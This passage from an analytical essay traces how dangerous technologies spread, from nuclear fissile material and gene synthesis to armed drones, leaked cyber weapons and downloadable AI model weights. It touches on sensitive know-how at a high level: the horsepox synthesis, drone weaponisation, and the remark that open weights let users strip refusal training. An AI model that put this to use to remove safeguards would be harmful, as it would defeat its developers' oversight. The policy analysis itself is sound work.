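The team also concluded that their weapon was credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. If they were right, a test ban does more to limit the power of weapons than to stop new countries from acquiring them. Israel and South Africa both built nuclear weapons without an acknowledged test, which is consistent with this conclusion.

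### Why fissile material is a chokepoint

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Weapon builders use two kinds, plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a state has to make it in a reactor and then extract it from dangerously radioactive fuel. Uranium is common, but over 99% of it is the wrong isotope, a variant of the element whose atoms have a slightly different weight. The isotopes are chemically identical, so enrichment plants have to separate them using a weight difference of about 1%.

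For the first decades, producing fissile material took the resources of an industrial power. The American wartime enrichment effort at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. Few states could build plants on that scale, and those that tried had difficulty hiding them, which made it easier for outsiders to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

The gas centrifuge weakened both effects. It is a cylinder that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope moves towards the wall. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able to supply one bomb a year (quoted in Milan's 2025 blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*). Such a plant, he wrote,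 would fit in a school cafeteria and might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, explained why centrifuges undermine inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects civil nuclear sites, tries to detect a move towards weapons early enough for governments to respond. A centrifuge plant uses little power and looks like any other industrial building, so a state may be able to hide one. A state with a declared plant can also convert it to weapons use before other governments have time to act. Centrifuges are also the cheapest way to make fuel for power stations, so any country with reactors has a legitimate reason to want them.

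### The Khan network

A secrecy understanding had covered centrifuge technology since 1960, according to the National Security Archive. Even so, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands for the European enrichment consortium Urenco, copied centrifuge designs after India's 1974 nuclear test. He took them home and used his European contacts to build the plant that made the fuel for Pakistan's first bomb. He then sold old parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya. North Korea also obtained centrifuge technology from him. Iraq suspected a trap and declined his offer.

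Montgomery argues that Khan's network slowed its customers down, contrary to the usual view that his theft opened the chokepoint for everyone. Khan had copied a centrifuge design that Urenco had already abandoned, and the plans were incomplete and didn't explain the designers' choices. Pakistan dropped a simpler centrifuge of its own to pursue Khan's. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the resulting design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two years for simple designs that countries developed themselves. Iran didn't test a centrifuge based on a new design until 2009.

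Because all the customers used the same parts, intelligence services could also trace them. By 2000 American and British agencies knew that Khan was supplying Libya, and in 2003 they had a ship intercepted after following its cargo from the factory. Knowledge of the machines later helped sabotage Iran's plants.

Montgomery's conclusion that the spread of centrifuges was, on balance, a success for non-proliferation seems too generous. It may hold for Libya, but Pakistan got its bomb fuel from centrifuges. He accepts that they also added to North Korea's stockpile, though its first test in 2006 used plutonium. SIPRI now estimates that North Korea may have assembled around 60 warheads. So Khan's sales did little to increase the number of nuclear states after Pakistan, but they probably enlarged North Korea's arsenal.

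### Kemp's case against supply-side controls

Kemp argued in a 2014 article that supply-side controls, such as export licences and technical secrecy, can no longer keep states from getting the means to make fissile material. Nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s, he wrote, without foreign help or any material that exporters could control. He drew on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British studies. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, which many or most developing countries could now assemble.

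Access grew in an unusual way, in that the technology stayed much the same while the industries of potential buyers caught up with it. Kemp said in an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

Kemp's twenty countries fall within the range of 15 to 25 that Kennedy gave for how many states would have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. His forecast was wrong, but the range is a fair estimate of how many states could make the material for them some decades later.

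Critics can reply that a state needs more than a feasible design. Montgomery distinguishes acquiring a technology from putting it into production and integrating it into an existing programme, and says many states fail at the later stages because of weak industry, poor management or lack of practical know-how. Kemp partly agrees. He told MIT News that a state has to know how to run a research programme, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have failed because they did not.

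Montgomery also argues that export controls produce warnings even when they don't block a purchase, as they did with Khan's customers. This is a good reason to keep them, but it doesn't address Kemp's main worry, that a state could build a simple machine from its own materials without ordering anything suspicious. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins took up Kemp's question of whether to restrict supply or influence what states want. He noted that the question had divided American nuclear specialists since 1945, and doubted that one article would settle it.

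### Why so few states have the bomb

The timing of the spread is the best evidence of how much the scarcity of material slowed it. Five states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1964, five more (Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea) did so by 2006, and none has since. If lack of material had been the main restraint throughout, the pace should have picked up once centrifuges became easier to build, but it slowed. Scarcity probably explains much of the delay up to the 1970s and much less of it since.

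The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which states signed from 1968, may also help explain why few states have nuclear weapons. Five nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament, and the other members promised not to acquire weapons and to accept inspections in return for help with civil nuclear technology. No state that joined with a promise not to acquire weapons has tested one while still a member. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal three years before its first test. The treaty may not fully explain this record, because states that didn't want a bomb had the least reason to refuse to sign. Iraq and Libya ran secret programmes as members, and Iran worked on centrifuges for more than 15 years before outsiders exposed its programme in 2002. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, notes that some scholars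 think the offer of civil technology led some states to build weapons they otherwise wouldn't have.

Trager gives more weight to security guarantees, in which a nuclear power promises to defend a state that forgoes nuclear weapons. These plausibly mattered for West Germany and Japan, which were rich, vulnerable to attack and technically able to build the weapons. They can't be the whole explanation, because Sweden and Switzerland also stopped pursuing nuclear weapons and belonged to no alliance.

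The remaining explanation is lack of demand. Kemp said that most states with the technology seem content to be able to build a weapon if they ever need one, and that they value good relations with the United States and others more than a bomb. Inferring a lack of interest from the lack of a weapon is easy but explains nothing, and Montgomery concedes that motivation is hard to study. Still, Italy and Sweden both developed centrifuges and never built weapons, and a shortage of material or technical skill doesn't explain why.

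Low demand seems the strongest explanation for the slow spread of nuclear weapons since about 1980, with the treaty and the guarantees working mainly by keeping demand low. An S-curve flattens when few potential adopters remain, but here many remain and have chosen not to adopt. The number of nuclear-armed states is therefore less stable than it looks, because a government can change its mind far faster than it can build an industry.

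### Iran and the treaty since 2025

Each of these restraints has come under pressure in the last two years. The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, published in Persian by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026), describes what happened in Iran. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The inspectors left, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September Iran signed an agreement in Cairo to restore inspections, but declared it void in November.

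A second war began on 28 February 2026. In September the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026).

The 2025 strikes severely damaged Iran's ability to make more material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the bombed plants as destroyed or badly damaged, and Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, had seen no sign that Iran was trying to rebuild. But Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which inspectors have never visited.

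No one outside Iran can account for the highly enriched uranium it has already made. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) puts the missing stockpile at 440.9 kg. Inspectors were at Iranian sites almost daily before June 2025. The International Atomic Energy Agency now says it cannot conclude that Iran has diverted no nuclear material, but this is not evidence of diversion. Iran has long denied wanting a bomb.

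Bombing can close a chokepoint for a time, but in Iran it also ended the inspections that showed where the material was. It may also have strengthened the motive to build a weapon. In 2014 Kemp worried that American support for the Arab Spring revolts, which had toppled Libya's ruler eight years after he gave up his programme, might lead states to rethink the value of nuclear weapons. Iran, which has no nuclear weapon, has now been through two bombing campaigns, while nuclear-armed North Korea has not been bombed.

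The Non-Proliferation Treaty is weaker as well. Its review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals expired in February. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that stockpiles of usable warheads grew by about 130 during 2025.

So far the renewed interest in nuclear weapons has not produced a tenth nuclear state. Germany and other European countries have asked about sharing arrangements with France and Britain. Tytti Erasto, a SIPRI researcher, told the German broadcaster DW that nuclear policy had changed drastically in Finland and Sweden since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and their entry into NATO. Both countries have sought the protection of states that already have the bomb.

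## Spread through cheaper and simpler tools: gene synthesis and drones

Most dangerous technologies don't require a material as scarce as enriched uranium. Their spread depends on how much money and knowledge a user needs, and ordinary commerce lowers both.

Prices fall as suppliers compete and build larger factories. Users need less skill because suppliers take over the skilled work. At first, even the inventors of a new laboratory technique can barely repeat it. Other laboratories learn it, someone writes down a reliable procedure, and a company sells a kit of pre-measured ingredients. Another company builds a machine that carries out the steps, or does the whole job for a fee. The customer then only has to know what to order, though the supplier's staff may know more than the inventors did.

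Drones changed in a similar way. A small four-rotor helicopter is unstable and stays level only because a computer keeps correcting the speed of each motor. Once manufacturers built that computer into the aircraft, a beginner could learn to fly one within minutes.

### Reading and writing DNA

DNA is a chain of chemical units called bases, whose order carries the instructions that cells use to build their parts. *Sequencing* determines the order of bases in a sample, and *synthesis* makes a new chain in whatever order the customer specifies. Suppliers usually make short chains first and join them into genes, which are often a thousand or more bases long.

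Robert Carlson, a biotechnology industry analyst, began collecting prices for both in 2000, mostly by calling people and searching technical notes. *The Economist* helped popularize the name "Carlson Curves" for his graphs. The table shows some of the prices from Carlson (2022), in US dollars per base.

| Year | Reading | Writing short chains | Writing whole genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 4.00 |
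| 2006 | 0.00075 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 2009 | 0.000008 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| 2014 | 0.0000016 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

Over eleven years, the price of reading DNA fell about 31,000-fold, halving about every nine months. The price of synthesizing whole genes fell 27-fold, halving every 28 months, and the price of short DNA chains fell 2.5-fold, taking more than eight years to halve. At those rates, a buyer with a thousandth of a leader's budget could afford the same amount of reading seven years after the leader, but would have to wait 23 years to afford as much gene synthesis. The overall cost of biotechnology is therefore too broad a measure to predict who will be able to do what.

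Carlson attributes the gap to demand. A company that has settled on a DNA sequence needs only one copy of it to make billions of products, so cheaper synthesis did not bring in much more money. The synthesis industry's revenue had hardly grown in ten years, and many suppliers went bankrupt, partly because they sold DNA for less than it cost to make. Sequencing boomed, though its price stopped falling for a time, which Carlson (2014) blamed on the lack of a serious competitor to Illumina, the dominant maker of sequencing machines. Sequencing is now also mostly automated. Carlson's *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* describes a machine that can read more than 30,000 human genomes a year, with each run taking a person only about an hour to start.

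Carlson warns that prices may not keep falling. His surveys put whole genes at two cents a base in 2017. BioBricks' *The research synthesis price index* (2026) lists four suppliers advertising 7 to 15 cents in August 2026. Advertised prices aren't directly comparable with Carlson's survey figures, so this doesn't prove that prices rose, but small customers have seen no continued fall. A gene of a thousand bases cost about $4,000 in 2003 and costs $70 to $150 at the 2026 advertised prices. Short chains made in tiny quantities on chips may be much cheaper, but Carlson could only place their price between a thousandth and a hundred-thousandth of a dollar per base.

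### From first demonstration to the classroom

Prices don't show how much skill a technique needs. *The Accelerating Pace of the Democratization of Biotechnology* (Jackson, Sumner and colleagues, *Nature Biotechnology*, 2019) is the fullest attempt to measure this skill. They worked for Gryphon Scientific, an American consultancy, and the Department of Homeland Security funded them.

The researchers traced 22 laboratory techniques, from protein purification (1937) to CRISPR gene editing (2012). They searched published papers, company histories and course materials to find when another laboratory first repeated each technique, when a company first sold products for it, when a company first offered to do it for a fee, and when a university first taught it in laboratory classes. They also rated the skill and money each technique needed at each stage on a four-point scale. "Medium" skill meant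 a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, and "low" meant no training beyond school biology. "Low" money meant the user needed no established laboratory. They then fitted a curve to predict how long new techniques would take to spread.

| Milestone | Median wait since invention, in years | Predicted wait for a technique invented in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Another laboratory repeats it | 1 | not given |
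| A company sells a kit or equipment | 7 | 1.6 |
| Medium skill is enough | 7 | 1.7 |
| Universities teach it in laboratory classes | 12 | 2.6 |
| Little money is enough | 12 | 3.9 |
| Low skill is enough | 13 | 4.3 |
| A company does it for a fee | 16 | 2.2 |

For a technique invented in 2030, they predicted a wait of 3.3 years until low skill is enough.

Their data support the idea that products replace some of the skill a technique requires. For 13 of the 22 techniques, medium skill became enough in the same year that a company first sold something for the technique. The method may explain part of this match, because the team chose the ratings itself and may have treated a new kit as the sign that a technique had become easier.

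Services let customers get the result without having the skill. A chemist first linked DNA bases artificially in 1955. Jackson and colleagues found no date by which an unskilled person could do it, but they found that companies were doing it for customers by 1984. Fee-for-service work also showed the fastest acceleration of anything they measured. A service still costs money and leaves a record, and some DNA suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences, so services can be used to limit access in a way that kits can't.

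The predicted acceleration is probably too strong. A study that ended in 2019 could not observe a delay of more than seven years for a technique invented in 2012. Two of the three newest techniques, both gene-editing methods that predate the 2012 one, have no date for when people with little skill could use them, and the fitted curve leaves them out. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that they could only include recent techniques that spread quickly, but call the problem minor because the trend holds over the whole period.

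The older techniques suggest that they are partly right. Techniques invented before 1970 took a median of 27 years to become usable with little skill, and those invented between 1973 and 1985 took a median of 15. Researchers had more than thirty years to observe both groups, so the 2019 cut-off can't explain much of the difference. But the predictions of three or four years rely heavily on a few recent successes.

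Koen Beumer, a social scientist at Utrecht University, objected to the word "democratization" in *Democratizing biotechnology requires more than availability* (Beumer, 2021). He argued that a democratic technology is one that the public helps to choose and govern, and that to equate democratization with wide availability is to assume the technology is desirable. Jackson's team replied that they had meant the word only in its dictionary sense, making something available to everyone. Their measure is therefore of access to single techniques. A dangerous project would need many techniques to work together, as well as the judgement to see why one had failed.

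### The horsepox synthesis

In 2017 it became public that the virologist David Evans and his colleague Ryan Noyce, at the University of Alberta in Canada, had used DNA from a commercial supplier to recreate horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists believed extinct. The work took about six months and cost about $100,000. The 2018 paper had three authors, one of whom headed the company that paid for the work.

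Critics said the work had made the return of smallpox easier to imagine and perhaps easier to bring about, for the sake of a vaccine that few people needed. Evans replied that the work only confirmed what specialists already expected, since another team had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. A World Health Organization committee that oversees smallpox research recorded that the project had not needed exceptional skill, money or time.

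Others disputed the claim about skill, because Evans had worked on this family of viruses for decades. The $100,000 project also took place in a laboratory that already had the equipment. It is therefore good evidence that experts can do such work with a small team and a modest budget, but poor evidence of what people without that experience could do.

### Armed aircraft: from three states to 54

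At first, only the richest air force had large armed drones. The United States tested an armed version of its Predator in early 2001 and first fired from one in Afghanistan that November. In 2010 only three countries had armed drones, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Fortune (2016) reported at least ten by February 2016. *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), a list that the British campaign group Drone Wars UK keeps up to date, had 54 in November 2026. The list covers medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones and leaves out those that destroy themselves on impact.

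These counts use different definitions, but together they imply that the number of states with armed drones doubled about every four years, far faster than the number with nuclear weapons has grown. The Australian Army Research Centre also currently counts 118 countries with armed drones, probably including smaller types.

Much of the growth came from new suppliers with cheaper aircraft. Chinese exports led the first wave. Since the start of 2021, 24 countries have acquired their first armed drones from Turkey, according to Drone Wars UK. BISI's *Turkey's Drone Industry* puts the price of a Bayraktar TB2, the best-known Turkish model, at about $5 million, compared with about $20 million for the American MQ-9 Reaper. Small Wars Journal's *Africa's Drone Revolution, By the Numbers* (2026) counts 1,959 drones bought by 34 African countries since 1980, more than half of them since 2020.

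When several countries sell armed drones, no single government can keep a buyer from getting them. The United States approved the sale of armed Reapers to the United Arab Emirates in 2020, then paused it under President Biden. By September 2022, Turkish sources had told Reuters that 20 Turkish TB2 drones had arrived in the Emirates.

A state can own drones without being able to use them well. Drone Wars UK suspects that Kyrgyzstan and Turkmenistan may have bought drones for prestige, and that contractors fly the ones in eastern Libya. Only one of Iraq's Chinese drones was reportedly working in 2019, after crashes and maintenance problems. States that can use their drones also make deadly mistakes. In December 2023, a Nigerian drone strike killed at least 85 civilians at a religious festival.

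### Hobby drones and armed groups

Armed groups have made armed drones by modifying commercial ones. In October 2016 the Islamic State (ISIS), which then held the Iraqi city of Mosul, killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining a drone with explosives hidden inside. Three months later it released a video of nearly a dozen attacks in which modified quadcopters, four-rotor drones sold to photographers and hobbyists, dropped munitions fairly accurately. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point lists both as firsts for the group in its introduction to Rassler's *The Islamic State and Drones* (2018). BISI's *The Weaponisation of Commercial Drones by Insurgent Groups* puts the price of such drones below $1,000, about a twenty-thousandth of the price of a Reaper military drone.

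The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, got more advanced drones from Iran, which also supplies Hezbollah in Lebanon and Hamas in Gaza, according to Global ECCO's *Rogues with Robots*. ADF Magazine, which the American military publishes for African readers, reports that the Houthis are now helping two Somali groups, al-Shabaab and the local branch of ISIS, develop their own drones.

In Myanmar, rebels against the military government adapted commercial drones and built their own. Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo (2026), in *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, a study for the United Nations disarmament institute, attribute the drones' rapid spread there to commercial parts, open instructions, improvised workshops and networks that share knowledge. Richard Horsey, who studies Myanmar for the International Crisis Group, calls drones a key element in the rebels' unprecedented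 victories (quoted in Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones*, 2025). The rebels' advantage shrank once the army, with Chinese and Russian help, learned to use drones and to counter them.

ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), from an organisation that records violent events worldwide, counts 469 armed groups that used drones in attacks at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. Counts from an earlier stage of the spread, or with a narrower definition, are much lower. DIIS's *Non-state armed groups in the sky*, from a Danish research institute, reports over 65 groups known to possess drones.

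Growth in ACLED's total of groups that have used drones appears to have slowed, although ACLED describes it as exponential since 2020. If 58 of the 469 groups were new in 2025, the other 411 were added at an average of about a hundred a year, assuming the count began in 2021. The early additions may be inflated, because groups that had used drones before the count began would still be counted as new. Even so, too few groups were added in 2025 for growth to be exponential. The total also can't fall within the five-year period, because groups that dissolve are still counted.

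The number of drone attacks can keep rising after the number of groups using drones levels off. The Guardian (2026) reports that ACLED recorded one drone attack in Colombia in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025. The defence ministry counted none, 61 and 333. Almost all of the country's major armed groups were believed to be using armed drones by 2025, so further growth in attacks will come mostly from existing users.

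### Ukraine and mass production

Ukraine relied on large drones when Russia invaded in 2022 and now depends on small ones. Its TB2s struck the advancing Russian columns in the first months, but at least eight crashed or were shot down, and Drone Wars UK has found few or no sightings of them since August 2022. American officials and Ukrainian pilots argued that the better and more expensive Reaper would suffer similar losses. Russia, whose own large drone was new, bought armed drones from Iran, a much poorer country.

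Both armies turned to small drones in large numbers. Many are FPV ("first-person view") drones, which pilots steer using live video from the drone's camera, usually into a target. President Volodymyr Zelensky met scepticism when he first promised a million drones a year. In July 2026 he said that Ukraine was making 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko, in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). A serviceman quoted in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) estimated that the country could make 8 to 9 million FPV drones alone in 2026.

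A government at war has reason to exaggerate such numbers, but the upward trend is clear whatever the exact total. In October the defence ministry said drone deliveries to its procurement agency had risen to almost 3.7 times their level in the same period of 2025. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) presents this as growth in production, though an agency can also receive more drones by buying a larger share of what factories already make.

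Ten million drones in one army still belong to one actor, so the number of drones does not show how many actors have access to them. But making and flying that many drones creates factories, trained pilots and a supply of parts that can serve other users later. Ukraine had no armed drones until 2019. On 1 July 2026 it issued its first export licence for finished combat drones, to supply cheap strike drones to the army of the United States, the country that invented the armed Predator.

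### Cronin's theory of "good enough" weapons

To explain why weapons like these spread and others don't, the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin distinguishes two kinds of technological revolution in *Power to the People*. In a closed one, as Small Wars Journal summarises her argument, "social, political, or economic forces" keep a new technology from the public, and nuclear weapons are the main example. In an open one, anyone can buy the technology, experiment with it and find new uses for it.

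Violent groups draw on open revolutions, and they prefer the kind of tools Cronin calls disruptive. According to a review from Air University Press, these are accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to carry and hide, and no longer at the cutting edge. In a list quoted by the American Physical Society (APS), they must also be effective and have several uses. Multiple uses matter because civilian customers pay for the factories and make it hard for a government to ban the product.

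Dynamite is Cronin's first case. Alfred Nobel patented it in 1867, and mines and railway builders bought it in huge quantities. Anarchists and other radicals then used it in a wave of bombings. According to War on the Rocks, Cronin collected 1,291 reported bombings and found that the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. She reads this as evidence that attacks followed production. The distance is weaker evidence than it looks, because factories were often near mines and industrial cities, where many of the bombers and their targets would have been anyway.

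Her second case is the Kalashnikov rifle, or AK-47, which the Soviet army adopted in the late 1940s. It was light, reliable and simple, and according to War on the Rocks it let small groups at least match government troops at close range. It gave them no way to counter tanks or aircraft. For a guerrilla, a rifle that still fired after poor maintenance was more useful than a more precise one that demanded training.

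Two cases of successful spread can't show that the listed traits caused it, since other weapons may have had the same traits and not spread. Hobbyists flew radio-controlled model aeroplanes for decades, but armed groups seldom used them, even though they were cheap, portable and legal. The planes were hard to fly, and quadcopters removed that difficulty. This fits Cronin's claim that simplicity matters as well as price.

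The reviewer for APS was unconvinced that terrorists could carry out the attacks Cronin expected from newer technologies. Hundreds of armed groups have since used drones, which answers that doubt for drones but not for gene synthesis, where buying the product is a much smaller part of the work. Cronin's summary for FFI's *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* compares digital technologies with dynamite rather than with nuclear weapons or tanks.

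### When the version that spreads is weaker

How far armed drones had spread by 2017 depends on the level of performance being measured. A Reaper can stay in the air for many hours and fire guided missiles at targets far from its base. Hardly any armed group has anything like it, so by that standard armed drones had barely spread beyond states. A quadcopter carries a small load for only a few miles, but it can drop a small explosive on soldiers. An armed group in Mosul already had that capability in 2017, about fifteen years after the first American drone strike.

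The answer therefore depends on which level of capability the analyst chooses. The useful level is the lowest one that can cause the harm in question, which may be far below the frontier, as Kennedy recognized about nuclear weapons.

A weaker version of a technology also limits the harm. One quadcopter is far below the catastrophic threshold, and a group would need a great many, with pilots and supplies, to come near it.

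A small customer who orders a gene receives the same molecule as a leading laboratory, even when paying less. Any gap between amateurs and experts comes from what they can do with the molecule after it arrives.

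## Spread through copying: leaked cyber weapons and downloadable AI models

A factory has to build every drone and a supplier has to make every gene, so each one costs money. With software, almost the whole cost is in writing the first copy. If writing a program costs F and each further copy costs c, the average cost per copy is F/n + c for n copies. Since c is close to zero, a program that cost $10 million to write averages about $10 a copy for a million users.

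Someone who obtains a copy without paying for development bears only the cost c. This changes the earlier calculation of how long a small actor must wait for training costs to fall. If the developer or a thief publishes the model, the wait ends that day.

Copying also leaves the original in place, so an owner may not notice a theft, and nobody can recall the copies. A copied program for breaking into computers can still lose its value, because it depends on a flaw in someone else's software and stops working on each machine whose owner repairs that flaw.

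### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers share files over a network. EternalBlue let an operator take control of a vulnerable computer without a password or any mistake by the computer's user. Former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years.

In August 2016 an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish NSA hacking tools. It released EternalBlue in April 2017. A month earlier, Microsoft had fixed the flaw that EternalBlue exploits, reportedly because the NSA had warned the company.

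| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft issues the repair | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry attack begins | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya attack begins | 105 |

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. EternalBlue let it spread from computer to computer on its own. Europol counted more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries within days. The attack disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, and the British health department later estimated that it cost the health service £92 million. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

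NotPetya started in Ukraine, inside an update to a widely used accounting program, and spread to companies around the world. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no way to recover their files. The shipping company Maersk alone lost $250 million to $300 million. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion and blamed the Russian military.

EternalBlue had reached new users without becoming more powerful. It was less useful in June than in April, because many computer owners had installed the patch. The NSA had used it quietly against chosen targets, while the people behind WannaCry and NotPetya let it spread wherever it could. NotPetya also stole passwords and used them to reach patched computers, so EternalBlue accounts for only part of the $10 billion.

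Cyber weapons can also spread through use, because an attack may give the target a sample. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a group it calls Buckeye, which other researchers link to China, was using a variant of one of the NSA's tools in March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published it. Symantec thought Buckeye might have rebuilt the tool after seeing it in an attack.

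### Spyware for sale

Governments that can't write tools like these can buy them. Commercial spyware can secretly read a phone's messages, track its location and switch on its microphone. The best-known product is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group, which says it sells only to governments. In 2016, the company reportedly charged $500,000 for installation and $650,000 to monitor ten phones.

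Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that at least 74 governments bought spyware or tools for extracting data from phones between 2011 and 2023. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in 2023 that more than 80 countries had bought commercial hacking software over the previous decade. That is about nine times as many countries as have nuclear weapons, and more than have large armed drones. The Carnegie count includes tools that work only when police already have the phone, and both counts include governments that may have stopped buying.

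Spyware companies sell a service, much as DNA suppliers do. They do the skilled work, and they usually keep control of the software and replace attack methods that phone makers have blocked, so a customer who loses the supplier soon loses the capability. Google's security researchers found 25 previously unknown flaws that attackers were exploiting in 2023 and traced 20 of them to commercial vendors.

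The vendors don't fully control who gets their attacks. In 2024 the same Google team reported that hackers working for the Russian government had used attacks identical or strikingly similar to those of NSO and another vendor, Intellexa. Google didn't know how the hackers had got them.

### Four routes out of an AI company

A trained AI model is also a file, made up mainly of the model's parameters, or *weights*. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), has 320 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary laptop's disk.

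An AI model spreads most simply when its developer publishes the weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, after two weeks of safety testing with partners, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can run such models without sending data to a company, adapt them to a task and rely on them not to change. But the developer can no longer watch for misuse, ban a user or withdraw the model. And people who have the weights can often easily undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

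Weights can also leak or be stolen. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted a link to the files on a public forum. Whoever takes the weights gets the model's full capabilities. The developer can still use the model but, like the NSA, may lose control over who else does.

A developer needs only a customer account for *distillation*, which means putting many questions to a strong model and training its own model on the answers. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford collected 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for under $500 and used them to improve a small LLaMA model for under $100 of computing. The result looked impressive in conversation, but later that year researchers at Berkeley found that such imitations mostly copied the stronger model's style and gained little ability on tasks that the examples didn't cover.

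The White House took a similar view in a memorandum of 23 April 2026, writing that models made through unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they may appear comparable on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), who quotes the passage in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true until a few months earlier but no longer always held, and gave the hacking ability of an earlier Z.ai model, GLM 5.1, as a counterexample. The Berkeley result can't settle this disagreement, since it came from small models and small sets of examples.

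A developer can distil only what the stronger model's owner lets customers see. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* uses this limit to explain why Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, did well on general tests but much worse at hacking. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training the model on the outputs of Fable, one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so Fable's outputs would contain few examples of advanced hacking. The explanation is plausible, but Moonshot may instead have trained Kimi K3 less on hacking.

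Finally, a rival can reach the same capability through its own work, helped by published research and by knowing that the goal is reachable. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which had similar scores in mathematics and programming. OpenAI then said it had evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, so R1 may have come from both independent work and copying.

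### Why an expensive model is cheap to run

A language model processes text in *tokens*, pieces of about three-quarters of a word. Many models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and these are called the active parameters. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion at a time, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. A model with N active parameters needs roughly 2N arithmetic operations to process each token. Training also requires calculating how to correct every parameter, which takes about another 4N operations, for a total of roughly 6N per token.

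Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations, and using it on n tokens takes 2Nn. Training thus takes 3D/n times as much computing as use, whatever the model's size. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, which took as much computing as generating 45 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. A simulated cyberattack that uses 100 million tokens takes about 1/450,000 of the computing that training did. These figures leave out the developer's experiments and failed runs, so developing the model took even more computing relative to using it.

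Running someone else's model costs little, based on AISI's figures. An attempt at one of its simulated attacks, with a limit of 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, two closed models from Anthropic (*closed* means the developer keeps the weights private). With open models, an attempt cost an estimated $46 using GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and $1.19 using DeepSeek V4 Pro. At the DeepSeek price, $10,000 would pay for about 8,400 attempts. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models elsewhere, so the actual costs may differ.

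The price of using a model at a fixed level of performance has also fallen faster than the cost of training one to that level. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match the 2022 version of ChatGPT on a set of exam questions. It fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that such prices were falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the task, with a median of 50-fold. The steepest falls were recent and may not last.

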